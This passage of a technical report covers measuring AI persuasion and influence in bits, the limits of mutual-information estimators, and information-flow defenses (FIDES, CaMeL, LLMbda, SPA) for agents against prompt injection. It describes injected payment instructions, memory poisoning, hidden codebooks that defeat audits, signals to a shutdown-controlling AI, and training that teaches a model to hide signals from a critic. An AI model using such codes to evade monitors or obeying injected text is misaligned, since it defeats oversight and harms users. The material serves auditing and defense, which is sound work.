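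The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues that pitted AI against debaters also included a fundraising trial. Each of the 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Whether AI is more persuasive than ordinary campaigning seems to depend on the model. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a 30-to-60-second campaign video. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an August 2025 trial in which four newer models had an average effect of 0.203 on yes-or-no outcomes, against 0.135 for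 human persuasion.

Researchers have also run trials during national elections. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports that conversations with a model advocating one of the leading candidates changed candidate preferences in the United States, Canada and Poland. The effects were larger than video ads typically produce. Nature Asia cautions that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might not carry over to a real campaign.

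Most of these trials instructed a model to persuade, so they are mainly evidence about a model's ability to influence people. To find out what an assistant does in ordinary use, an auditor would have to randomize access to the assistant under its usual instructions, or compare its default answers with some alternative, as the Yale researchers did.

### From percentage points to bits

Trials report effects in percentage points, but a rule based on mutual information sets a limit in bits. Suppose a random half of a population sees an AI's message, and support for a policy is 60% among them and 50% among everyone else. Overall support is then 55%. The mutual information between seeing the message and supporting the policy is

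$$I=H(0.55)-\tfrac12 H(0.6)-\tfrac12 H(0.5)\approx 0.9928-0.4855-0.5=0.0073\text{ bits}.$$

This is a tiny number for a large political effect, which in an electorate of a million means 50,000 more supporters. By comparison, 402 of the 500 simulated male users in the AdFisher experiment saw the main executive-jobs ad, as did 60 of the 500 female ones, so the gender setting carried about 0.37 bits of information on whether a user saw it.

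For small shifts, mutual information grows with the square of the shift, so halving the shift cuts the bits to about a quarter. The table assumes that half the population sees the message and that support is 50% without it. The last column shows roughly how many people a simple trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level.

| Rise in support | Mutual information | People needed |
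|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.00007 bits | 78,000 |
| 5 points | 0.0018 bits | 3,100 |
| 10 points | 0.0073 bits | 770 |
| 20 points | 0.030 bits | 180 |

The number of people needed is about 5.7 divided by the mutual information, so checking a strict limit in bits requires many people. Asking participants for their opinions beforehand can reduce the number considerably.

An auditor may also need to go the other way and ask how large a shift a limit in bits allows. Pinsker's inequality answers this. It says that if two distributions differ by d in the probability they give to some event, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is at least (2/ln 2)d² bits. Mutual information is the average divergence between each group's distribution and the overall one. If a share w of people see the message and it shifts support by δ, those who saw it differ from the overall average by (1 − w)δ and the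 rest by wδ. Averaging the two bounds gives

$$I\ge \frac{2}{\ln 2}\,w(1-w)\,\delta^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |\delta|\le\sqrt{\frac{I\ln 2}{2w(1-w)}}.$$

When half the people see the message, this simplifies to |δ| ≤ 1.18√I. A limit of 0.0073 bits then guarantees a shift of at most 10.1 points, close to the 10 points in the example. The guarantee applies to any yes-or-no question about the outcome. For example, if the mutual information is calculated for a person's entire ballot, the same bound applies to her vote in every race on it.

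The guarantee is much weaker when the groups are unequal. If only 1% of people see the message, the same limit guarantees only that the shift is below about 51 points. A message that raised support from 50% to 95% among that 1% would comply. If everyone sees the message, mutual information is zero whatever the message's effect, so the limit guarantees nothing. A limit in bits therefore means little unless the rule also fixes the share of people exposed. In a randomized trial the auditor chooses that share, and an even split gives the strongest guarantee.

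An auditor who measures influence in either percentage points or bits can miss effects that cancel out, as in the earlier example of followers and contrarians, unless the auditor has recorded what distinguishes the two groups.

### Slow effects, spillover and missing control groups

A short trial misses influence that takes time to build. In one of Tschantz and colleagues' experiments, Google took about 30 hours of browsing to infer a simulated user's gender, so an auditor who stopped after a day would have found no effect on the settings page. Gausen describes a month-long trial in which 3,500 people talked with AI systems that varied in how strongly they encouraged a personal relationship. Over the month, participants sought more AI companionship but enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood at the time, which is all a single session would have shown, but brought no long-term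 psychological or social benefit.

Short trials can also exaggerate influence, because many effects fade. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the five-to-ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Mutual information grows with the square of the shift, so it fell roughly 46-fold. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But those participants had talked with the AI only briefly, and the researchers leave open whether regular conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

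Spillover occurs when treating one participant affects another. Tschantz and colleagues tested for it by comparing browsers that collected ads alone with browsers that ran alongside seven others. In one run, the browsers running alone received 37 different ads and those running alongside others received 25. Three repetitions showed the same pattern. The permutation test remains valid despite spillover because it tests whether the treatment affects anyone at all, but an estimate of the effect's size may be wrong. Suppose a conversation with a news assistant raises support for a candidate by 10 points, and participants then talk to friends in the control group, whose support rises by 4. The estimated effect will be 6 points, the difference between the groups, even though the assistant raised support in both.

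An auditor could reduce spillover between friends by assigning whole towns instead of individuals. But the experiment would then have far fewer units, because each town would count as one. With five treated towns and five untreated ones, p could not fall below 1/252, even if millions of people lived in them.

The hardest case is a system that everyone already uses. Tschantz and colleagues note that treating all of Google as one experimental unit leaves a sample of one. Similarly, if nearly every voter has consulted the same assistant for a year, so has the control group in a new trial. The trial can then measure the effect of one more conversation, but not the effect the assistant has already had on public opinion. If the assistant had already moved every voter by 10 points, both groups would start out shifted by the same amount, and the trial would not detect the change.

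The operator could prevent this by randomly choosing some people, or preferably towns, to receive the assistant later than everyone else. The operator would have to do this before the launch, because an auditor who arrives afterward cannot undo the assistant's past influence on users, even by taking it away from some of them.

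## Estimating mutual information from text

In the last section's examples, a person either saw the AI's message or didn't, so the treatment had only two values and its mutual information with the vote was easy to calculate. A rule about everything an assistant writes is much harder to check, because two long answers are almost never identical. Suppose an auditor has N pairs, each consisting of an answer from the news assistant and the vote of the user who read it, and wants to certify that the mutual information between answers and votes is below some small limit. She would have the same problem showing that the assistant doesn't tailor its answers to users' politics, since mutual information is the same in both directions.

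### How large a guaranteed lower bound can be

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every method of estimation. Take any method that turns N samples into a number B and guarantees that, whatever the distribution, the true mutual information is at least B with probability 99%. If N is at least 50, then with probability at least 96%,

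$$B \le 2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is about 1.44 bits, so a million samples can guarantee at most about 47 bits. A billion samples would raise this only to 67.

The proof relies on the fact that a text can't carry more information about something than its own entropy. Any distribution over texts can be altered by keeping the probabilities of the most likely texts and spreading the remaining probability evenly over a limited number of others. If that number is a large enough multiple of N², a sample of N texts probably won't contain any of the rarer texts twice, so samples from the two distributions will look the same. But the altered distribution's entropy is only about 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that is reliable for every distribution can't give a higher estimate than that for the altered one, so it can't give a higher estimate for the original either.

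Real texts can easily exceed this limit. McAllester and Stratos estimated, without a guarantee, that pairs of related news articles share about 120 bits. The limit doesn't matter for a vote between two candidates, because the mutual information can't exceed 1 bit. It also doesn't matter when an auditor wants to prove a violation, because she needs only a small lower bound, such as 0.1 bits. To certify compliance, she needs an upper bound, which is harder to get.

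### A hidden code

Suppose the protected variable is a user's answers to 40 yes-or-no questions, with all 2⁴⁰ combinations (about a trillion) equally likely. One assistant picks its message uniformly at random from 2⁴⁰ possible messages. Another uses a secret, randomly generated codebook that assigns a different one of those messages to each combination of answers. The mutual information between the message and the answers is 0 bits for the first assistant and 40 bits for the second.

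With 10,000 samples, there are about 50 million pairs of messages, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2⁴⁰. The chance of any repeat is therefore about 5 in 100,000. Without repeats, the auditor sees 10,000 different combinations of answers next to 10,000 different messages, and every such pairing is equally likely under both assistants. A test that wrongly flags the random assistant 1% of the time would flag the codebook assistant at most about 1.01% of the time. An upper bound that is reliable for every distribution would therefore have to be at least 40 bits for the random assistant too, which makes it useless.

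A codebook can hide a single bit in the same way. Suppose we flip a coin in advance for each of the 2⁴⁰ messages, and the result determines which of two candidates that message's readers will vote for. Each vote then depends entirely on the message, but in a sample where no message repeats, the votes look like fair coin flips.

This is far-fetched for human readers, who tend to react similarly to similar answers. It is more plausible if the reader is another AI that has the codebook and can operate a shutdown switch. An auditor who guessed the codebook could test for it directly, but there would be an enormous number of possible codebooks to choose from.

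Repeating an input lets the auditor tell the codebook from the random assistant. If she submits the same 40 answers twice, the codebook produces the same message both times, while the random assistant would do so only once in a trillion trials. To detect the hidden bit, she could show one message to 20 readers. If the message had no effect on their votes, all 20 would vote the same way only about once in 524,000 trials.

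An AI could make this harder by starting each message with random characters that select one of many codebooks. The same 40 answers would then produce a different message each time. An operator who controls the model's random numbers could force the opening characters to repeat, but an outside auditor usually couldn't.

### Testing for conditional independence

Several measures in earlier sections, including contamination, transfer entropy and infiltration, are conditional mutual informations. Each is zero only if two variables X and Y are independent given a third variable Z. For the news assistant, X might be its answer, Y the user's vote and Z the user's earlier opinions.

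Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no general test of conditional independence works when Z is continuous. If a test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then it detects no real dependence more than 5% of the time, however large the sample. Ordinary independence is easier to test because an auditor can shuffle all the answers among the users, as in the permutation test. To test independence given Z, she can shuffle answers only among users with the same value of Z, and no two users share exactly the same value when Z is continuous.

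Even dependence that is not slight can be impossible to detect. Shah and Peters showed that some dependent distributions differ from every conditionally independent one by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event, and no valid test can detect them.

It doesn't help much that text is discrete. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* that a test's power depends on how often the same value of Z recurs. Suppose Z is a conversation history with 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely versions, which is fewer than a short paragraph can have. By their bound, a test with a false-alarm rate of 5% and 10,000 samples detects any given dependence at most 5.003% of the time.

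An auditor must therefore make an assumption about the data, such as that small differences in Z make little difference to X and Y. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence: an adaptive binning perspective* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) studies a test that relies on this assumption. The auditor groups users with similar histories, shuffles the answers within each group, and checks whether the real data show a stronger link than the shuffled data. Earlier theory suggested about 40 groups for 10,000 users. The paper shows that even 5,000 groups of two lose only a constant amount of power if the relationship varies smoothly with Z. This smoothness is doubtful for text, because two histories that differ only by the word "not" may lead to opposite answers.

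Shah and Peters instead suggest predicting X from Z and Y from Z, then testing whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The test needs only reasonably accurate predictions, but it misses any dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated.

They also note that a valid test exists when the distribution of X given Z is known. This exception could be useful for AI systems because a language model calculates the probability of each word it might write. If Z is the model's entire input, the operator knows the distribution of X exactly. The operator could generate fresh answers to each logged input and check whether users' votes are more closely linked to the answers they read than to the fresh ones. Because the model chose the original answers partly at random, a closer link would also be evidence of a causal effect. But the test controls only false alarms, so it would still miss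 a hidden codebook.

### Estimators and their errors

The oldest way to estimate mutual information is binning, which sorts the data into cells and counts how often each combination occurs. It fails badly on text. If 10,000 answers are all different, each appears with only one vote, so the answer seems to determine the vote. If the votes are evenly split, binning by exact wording then gives an estimate of 1 bit, even if the answers have no effect.

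Nearest-neighbor methods avoid fixed cells by measuring the distance from each data point to its neighbors. They work well in a few dimensions, but Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) note in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that traditional methods often break down beyond about ten dimensions, because the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text, usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

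In 2018, researchers introduced neural estimators such as MINE and InfoNCE, which train a network, called a critic, to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. The better the critic does, the higher the estimate, which is in principle a lower bound on the true value. InfoNCE's estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of samples it compares at once, which is 7 bits for 128 samples. "Mutual Information Neural Estimation", which introduced MINE, claimed that a moderate number of samples was enough for an accurate estimate, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof.

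Their own alternative was to train one language model to predict a text by itself and another to predict it from a related text, then subtract the second model's average surprise from the first's. This produced the figure of 120 bits for news articles, and about 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. For randomly shuffled pairs, whose true mutual information should be near zero, it gave about −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Errors of that size don't matter much next to 120 bits, but they are hundreds of times larger than the 0.0073 bits that corresponded to a 10-point shift in support.

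More recent benchmarks show that accuracy depends heavily on how researchers prepare the data. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared nearest-neighbor methods, neural lower bounds and newer methods based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, and found that none was best overall. The table gives the errors of four methods on pairs of images from the same class, where the true mutual information was 2.3 nats.

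| Method | Raw images of digits | Photos reduced to 16 numbers | Photos reduced to 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors (KSG) | Too slow | 0.00 | Too slow |
| Neural lower bound (MINE) | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Neural lower bound (InfoNCE) | Too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Diffusion model (MINDE-C) | 0.51 | 0.12 | Unstable |

On raw photos, the neural lower bounds failed completely. Once a separate network had compressed the photos, their estimates were almost perfect.

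Results near zero matter most for a prohibition. When the images in a pair were unrelated, MINE's error was 0.00, but MINDE-C's was 0.06 or 0.07 nats (about 0.1 bits), and a variant of MINDE-C was off by about 4 nats. An auditor who chose the wrong estimator could therefore accuse a harmless system of a large violation.

Text benchmarks also start from compressed data. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) uses film reviews that the language model BERT had turned into embeddings, with true mutual information from 2 to 10 bits. A corrected version of InfoNCE followed the true values most closely. A simpler estimator did about as well on artificial data but worse on images and text.

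These results probably overstate how well the methods would work in an audit. Researchers know the true mutual information because they construct pairs of texts that share only a class, such as two positive reviews. That class is an obvious feature that embeddings represent well, but an assistant's influence on voters could depend on much subtler features.

Other recent work makes explicit assumptions about the form of the dependence. In *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas*, Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025) use flexible networks to model each variable separately and a simpler model for the dependence between them, so that the estimate needs less data.

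Abdelaleem and colleagues assume that only a few underlying factors link the two variables, even if each variable has many dimensions. On artificial data that fit this assumption, their method gave reliable estimates with 500 dimensions and as few as 256 samples. The method repeats the estimate on smaller subsets to check whether it depends on sample size, gives a confidence interval, and flags results that look unreliable. These checks are an advance for ordinary scientific data, but they can't detect the codebook. A sample without repeats looks the same as one from the random assistant, so the method would treat both alike and could report a value near zero as reliable.

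### Why a summary gives only a lower bound

Compressing a text makes estimates more accurate, but the estimates then describe the compressed version. According to the data-processing inequality, no processing of a text Y can increase its information about a variable V:

$$I(V;g(Y)) \le I(V;Y).$$

Here g(Y) could be an embedding, a list of topics or a score for political slant. The two sides are equal if g(Y) is enough to recover the original text. Suppose an assistant signals which of two candidates to support by writing "but" or "however". A list of topics would drop this signal and could have zero mutual information with the vote, although the full text has 1 bit.

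We can therefore use a summary to prove a violation, but not to prove compliance. If the slant score carries at least 0.1 bits about the vote, so does the text, but the text may carry a great deal even when the score carries nothing. Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that compressing two variables separately can miss the signal they share. A summary may thus preserve most of a text's content and still lose the small part related to votes.

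The inequality helps the operator if the AI can affect the protected variable only through the summary. If an AI can communicate with its shutdown system only by choosing one of four options on a form, each choice carries at most 2 bits, whatever the AI writes elsewhere.

When there are only a few possible messages, auditors can also get an upper bound from data. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (Stefani, Huber and colleagues, 2013) derives intervals that hold for any distribution with a known, finite number of values. The paper tests these intervals on 100,000 samples of a fair coin flip copied correctly nine times in ten, where the true mutual information is again 0.53 bits. The simplest 95% interval ran from 0.38 to 0.69 bits, and a refined one from 0.52 to 0.55.

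The simplest interval needs many samples when the limit is strict. With two messages and two candidates, it takes about 100 million samples to get within 0.0073 bits. A standard confidence interval for the difference between two percentages would need far fewer. The number of samples grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of possible messages, so the method can't be used for free text.

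### Training a model to lower the estimate

A developer might want to use an estimate of mutual information as a penalty in training. This is riskier than using it in an audit, because training rewards any change that lowers the estimate, whether or not it lowers the mutual information.

Suppose an assistant's answers reveal a user's party through one obvious word choice, which a critic detects and estimates at 1 bit. The developer penalizes this, and training leads the assistant to make two word choices instead. Each is "but" or "however" with equal probability, and the two match if the user belongs to one party and differ if she belongs to the other. As in the earlier exclusive-or examples, a critic that scores the choices separately estimates 0 bits, even though together they reveal her party completely. This can happen without the assistant intending to conceal anything, because training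 favors versions whose signals the critic can't detect.

Updating the critic during training would catch this trick, but a more complicated code could replace it. The underlying problem is that the estimate is a lower bound. A valid lower bound guarantees only that the true value is at least that high, so a developer can lower the estimate without lowering the true value.

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) examines the opposite goal, training networks to raise an estimate of mutual information. The networks often captured only a few of the factors that two images shared, because those were enough for a good score. The paper also describes earlier networks that had to work out how patches of a photo fit together, and could do this by using color fringes from the camera lens instead of learning what the photo showed. These results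 give a reason to expect that training will find shortcuts in the measure, though they don't prove that a penalized chatbot would hide information.

An upper bound would be safer to train against, and one is available in a special case. Suppose the operator changes only the user's party in the prompt and wants to know how much the answer Y reveals about it. The mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y | party). The model's own word probabilities give the second term. For the first, the operator can use the average log loss of any other model that predicts the answers without being given the party, since this loss is never less than H(Y). Subtracting the second term from that loss gives an upper bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error.

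This method would expose a codebook, because the model's own probabilities show that it always produces the same message for a given input. McAllester and Stratos showed that sampling error in the average surprise shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. If the surprise never exceeds 500 bits per answer, a million answers are enough to estimate its average to within about 0.7 bits at 95% confidence. This precision can rule out a 40-bit code but not a small slant. The method also doesn't measure influence on votes, because nobody knows the probability of each vote after each possible answer.

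### Weaker rules that auditors can check

Given these limits, an operator may do better to promise something weaker that an auditor can verify. One option is to limit usable information, which is the improvement in prediction that an observer with limited abilities can get from a text. Let F be the set of prediction rules the observer can use. The usable information in Y about V is

$$I_F(Y\to V)=\min_{f\in F}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(V)\big]-\min_{f\in F}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(V\mid Y)\big],$$

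where the first term is the observer's lowest average surprise without the text and the second is the lowest with it. If F contains every possible rule, this equals mutual information. In the example with two word choices, it is 0 bits for an observer who can only add up the evidence from separate words, and 1 bit for one who can compare them.

The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. Decoding a message can increase the information an observer can use, even though it doesn't increase the mutual information. For example, an encrypted message may contain no usable information for someone without the key but a lot for someone who has it.

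If F is small enough, the best rule on a moderate sample will also be close to the best on new data, so an auditor can get an upper bound as well as a lower one. This is realistic for simple statistical models, but with large neural networks she can't be sure that training found the best rule, so she can report only how well her best predictor did. For example, if it guessed 50.2% of votes correctly in 10,000 new conversations in an evenly split electorate, she could say with 95% confidence that the predictor's true accuracy was below about 51.2%. Another auditor could repeat that test or try to beat it with a better predictor.

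The choice of observer determines what the rule protects against. A rule against influencing voters should use an observer that detects at least as much in a text as voters do, and the experimenter still has to randomize the answers to rule out confounding. A rule against secret signals between AI systems should use an observer at least as capable as the receiving system, but the auditor may have no way to give the observer the systems' secret codebook.

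Ozair and colleagues suggest a different substitute for mutual information, based on how far the data would have to move to make the two variables independent. Large differences between texts then count more than small ones, which makes the measure easier to estimate reliably. But someone has to define the distance between texts, and a small change in wording, such as a different election date, can have a large effect on a vote.

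Regression offers a simpler test. *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (Bowsher and Voliotis, 2014) proves a lower bound on mutual information that depends only on how well one variable predicts the average of another. If a score for an answer's slant explains 20% of the variation in readers' later opinions, the bound is 0.16 bits. The bound requires the predicted averages to follow a normal distribution and each slant score to correspond to a different average opinion. Like every lower bound, it can show that an assistant broke the rule but not that the assistant complied.

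## Information-flow control in language-model agents

An operator who controls the software around an AI doesn't always have to estimate the AI's influence from samples, because she can build the software to make some kinds of influence impossible. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built such systems for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as an inbox or a bank account. Their main concern was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in an email, file or web page that it will read. The untrusted source in these systems is therefore a stranger, but the same methods can also restrict the AI.

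Suppose a user asks an email assistant to pay this month's invoice from her plumber. While looking for it, the assistant opens a message in which a stranger tells it to send £900 to another account. The protected variable is the payment, and the influence channel runs from the message through the model to the bank.

The simplest defense is a line in the prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in emails. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out that the stranger's text still reaches the model, so this defense depends on how the model responds. Information-flow control limits what the agent can do even if the model obeys the stranger.

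### Labels on data

In information-flow control, every value carries a label that records where it came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes such labels in FIDES, an agent system from Microsoft. The simplest version has two labels, trusted and untrusted. A more detailed version lists everyone who could have written the value, and when a program combines two values, the result gets both lists. A payment order that takes the account from the user's address book and the amount from a stranger's email would carry the label {user, stranger}.

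FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. For a consequential action such as a payment, its basic rule requires both the decision to call the tool and all the details of the call to be trusted. Once the assistant has read the stranger's message, everything it writes counts as untrusted, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt shaped which parts of a response. FIDES would therefore refuse the £900 payment.

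It would also refuse the plumber's payment. In Costa and colleagues' tests, a basic agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks without these checks and only 37.5% with them.

The usual remedy is the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed. One model plans but never sees untrusted data, and a second, quarantined model reads untrusted data but can't use tools. The email assistant would then work as follows:

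1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a plan: find the plumber's latest email, extract the amount due, and pay it to the plumber's account in the address book.
2. The software stores the email in a variable whose contents the planner can't see.
3. The quarantined model extracts the amount, which keeps the label "untrusted".
4. The software checks the payment. The decision to pay and the account number are trusted, but the amount is not.

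Whether the payment goes through depends on the policy. A strict policy refuses it, because anyone could have forged the invoice. A looser one accepts an untrusted amount as long as the recipient is trusted, so a forger could change how much the plumber gets but could not redirect the money. The labels can enforce either policy, but someone has to choose one.

### What each system proves

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, presents CaMeL, which combines the dual-LLM pattern with labels. CaMeL's planner writes a program, and the system tracks where each value came from and who may receive it. CaMeL has no proof of noninterference, and in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in how it tracked information through a program's branches and across repeated attempts at a task.

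Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES satisfies explicit secrecy, which means that for a given series of agent actions, changing the secret data the agent handles cannot change any data that outsiders are allowed to see. This property doesn't cover implicit flows, which are what outsiders could infer from which actions the agent took. The researchers considered noninterference too restrictive because it would allow an agent that had read anything secret to take almost no actions that outsiders can observe.

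Garby and colleagues prove more for LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Their theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes and runs while the agent is working. It guarantees that untrusted data can't affect trusted results unless the program explicitly endorses the data as trusted. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The software that runs the agents and calls the model is also written in Lean, and the proofs apply directly to it.

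The theorem has one exception, for programs that stop early or never finish. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of each trusted result under two different emails. They may add up to less than 1, because the program may not finish. The theorem requires only that both fit under a single distribution ω:

$$\mu(q)\le\omega(q)\ \text{ and }\ \nu(q)\le\omega(q)\ \text{ for every result } q,\qquad \sum_q\omega(q)\le 1.$$

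If the program always finishes, μ and ν must be identical, so the stranger has no influence. But suppose one email leads to a payment to the plumber half the time, another leads to a payment to the stranger half the time, and the program otherwise halts without paying anyone. The definition allows this because both cases fit under an ω that gives each payment a probability of one half. A program could behave this way by picking a payee at random and halting whenever the email names a different one. The guarantee is therefore weak for an agent that often halts.

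A second theorem shows that no matter how much untrusted data a program endorses, the endorsements can't cause secret data to leak into public results. The user could still lose money to a forged invoice, but endorsing the invoice would not reveal her bank balance.

Both theorems assume that engineers have labeled the data sources correctly and placed checks on every sensitive tool. Their guarantees also cover only the information flows that the system tracks. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) make this point about their own system in *Language-Based Agent Control*, where a type checker rejects an agent's program before it runs if the program breaks the policy. For example, it can ensure that a bibliography contains only entries from a particular database, because the agent has no other way to create an entry of the required type. They stress that the whole agent, including the code that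 retries failed attempts, must be inside the checked language.

### What the guarantees cost

Most of these systems have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, where attackers plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o and no defense, 152 attacks succeeded against Costa and colleagues' basic agent. FIDES let through 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With the checks on, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks, depending on the environment, compared with 70% to 99% for the undefended agent.

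The researchers labeled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The test therefore shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right. It doesn't show how well someone could label a real inbox without knowing where the attacks would come from.

Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent called Randori on the 16 banking tasks, each paired with nine attacks. They ran each pairing three times on each of three models, and Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs. The table compares Randori with CaMeL on the two models they used for both. CaMeL's totals are smaller because some of its attacked runs didn't finish.

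| System | Tasks completed without attacks, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed without attacks, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75% | 65% | 2 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Not reported | 54% | Not reported | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 67% | 71% | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 38% | 38% | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

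Randori was about as useful as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off. Turning them on cut CaMeL's usefulness roughly in half. But with only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so a sizable difference could have gone unnoticed. Randori's policies are also somewhat looser than CaMeL's, and its planner can write endorsements into its own plans, so part of its advantage over CaMeL with the checks on comes from being more permissive.

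The attack figures are weaker evidence about labels than they seem. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning before reading untrusted data is usually enough to stop it. Even without its policy checks, CaMeL let through only five attacks.

Both attacks that succeeded against Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent had endorsed the file because the user had told it to follow the file. Without endorsement, Randori would block the attack but could not do the task. A label shows who could have written a request, but not whether the request is honest. Garby and colleagues note that other systems fail on similar cases, and they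 regard these as a limit of information-flow control in general.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proposes a weaker guarantee that allows the influence a task needs. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. Dongol proves that any plan meets this standard on finite runs if the system permanently withdraws every tool an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted data. The proof assumes that each injection is a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. An email assistant built this way would lose its payment tool when it opened the inbox, so it could never pay an invoice it found there.

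### Answers from a short list

Costa and colleagues also suggest allowing untrusted values that can carry only a little information. FIDES's labels can record a value's type as well as its source. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, a choice from k options at most log₂ k bits, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy could accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer in a decision where it would reject an untrusted sentence.

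The email assistant could have the quarantined model classify each message as an invoice, a question, an advertisement or something else. Whatever the message says, its author can influence only which of the four labels is returned, which is at most 2 bits. Unlike an estimate from free text, this upper bound requires no samples.

The bound holds only if the list is fixed in advance. Garby and colleagues show how to enforce this in LLMbda by trusting a value only if it matches an entry on a fixed list, but they leave a formal proof of the bound to future work. If the program behaves differently when the quarantined model returns nothing, that counts as a fifth possibility, and the limit rises to 2.3 bits.

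These bits add up over repeated use. In m answers from a list of k options, there are kᵐ possible sequences, so the total influence is at most

$$m\log_2 k \text{ bits}.$$

An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, or about 26.6 bits, so a program could reveal a stranger's account number by combining the answers to 27 yes-or-no questions about the stranger's email. Leaks from halting add up in the same way. A single failed run may reveal only one bit, but each retry can reveal another.

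One response is to limit the total amount of secret information an agent can read. *L3M* (2026) describes a system that counts this information against the limit as the agent reads it. The data-processing inequality implies that the agent can't leak more about the secret than it has read, however much it writes afterward. The system counts the length of the data in bits after any lossless encoding, which on average is at least as large as the information the data carries. An operator could use the same method for integrity by counting every bit a payment program reads from emails. But the bound fails if any information gets through uncounted, and it can be very loose. A 100-character note stored at 8 bits per character counts as 800 bits, even if its author was only choosing between two standard notes.

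Many ordinary tasks also need answers that can't come from a short list. Payments, as Garby and colleagues point out, need account numbers and amounts. FIDES's benchmark tests left out the feature that restricts answers to a list, because the researchers found it unnecessary for most of the tasks. As with the power switch, a few bits can also do a lot of harm, for example if the answer "invoice" triggers a £10,000 payment.

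### Agents with a memory

When an agent remembers earlier conversations, untrusted data from one conversation can do harm in a later one. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, she asks the agent to pay it. If the account number has lost the label marking it as untrusted, it looks like part of the agent's trusted memory.

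The SPA system stores each result with its label. On Tuesday, the planner receives a description of what the agent saved, such as "an invoice with an amount and an account", but never the contents. It writes a complete plan, which SPA checks before any tool runs. When the plan retrieves the account number, the number keeps its original label, and SPA rejects the payment if the policy requires a trusted account.

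On the ordinary AgentDojo tasks, planning everything in advance stopped all but four of 949 attacks. Adding the label checks stopped those four as well, but reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. When Girrens and Wang split the tasks into multi-turn conversations, the checks reduced the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.2% and the task completion rate from 62.5% to 35.3%. The 0.2% includes two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks although SPA had rejected the plan.

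These results are weak evidence about attacks through memory. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used mainly targets what the agent reads during the current task. Even when they turned off the label checks and showed the planner the stored data, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded. The case for keeping labels on stored data therefore rests mostly on the design.

### Labels that may be wrong

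Sometimes the software has to guess a label. For example, a classifier may estimate a 45% chance that one message in a conversation is confidential and a 25% chance that another is. If the agent tries to send a summary of both to an outsider, a monitor that checks each message against a 50% threshold will let the summary through.

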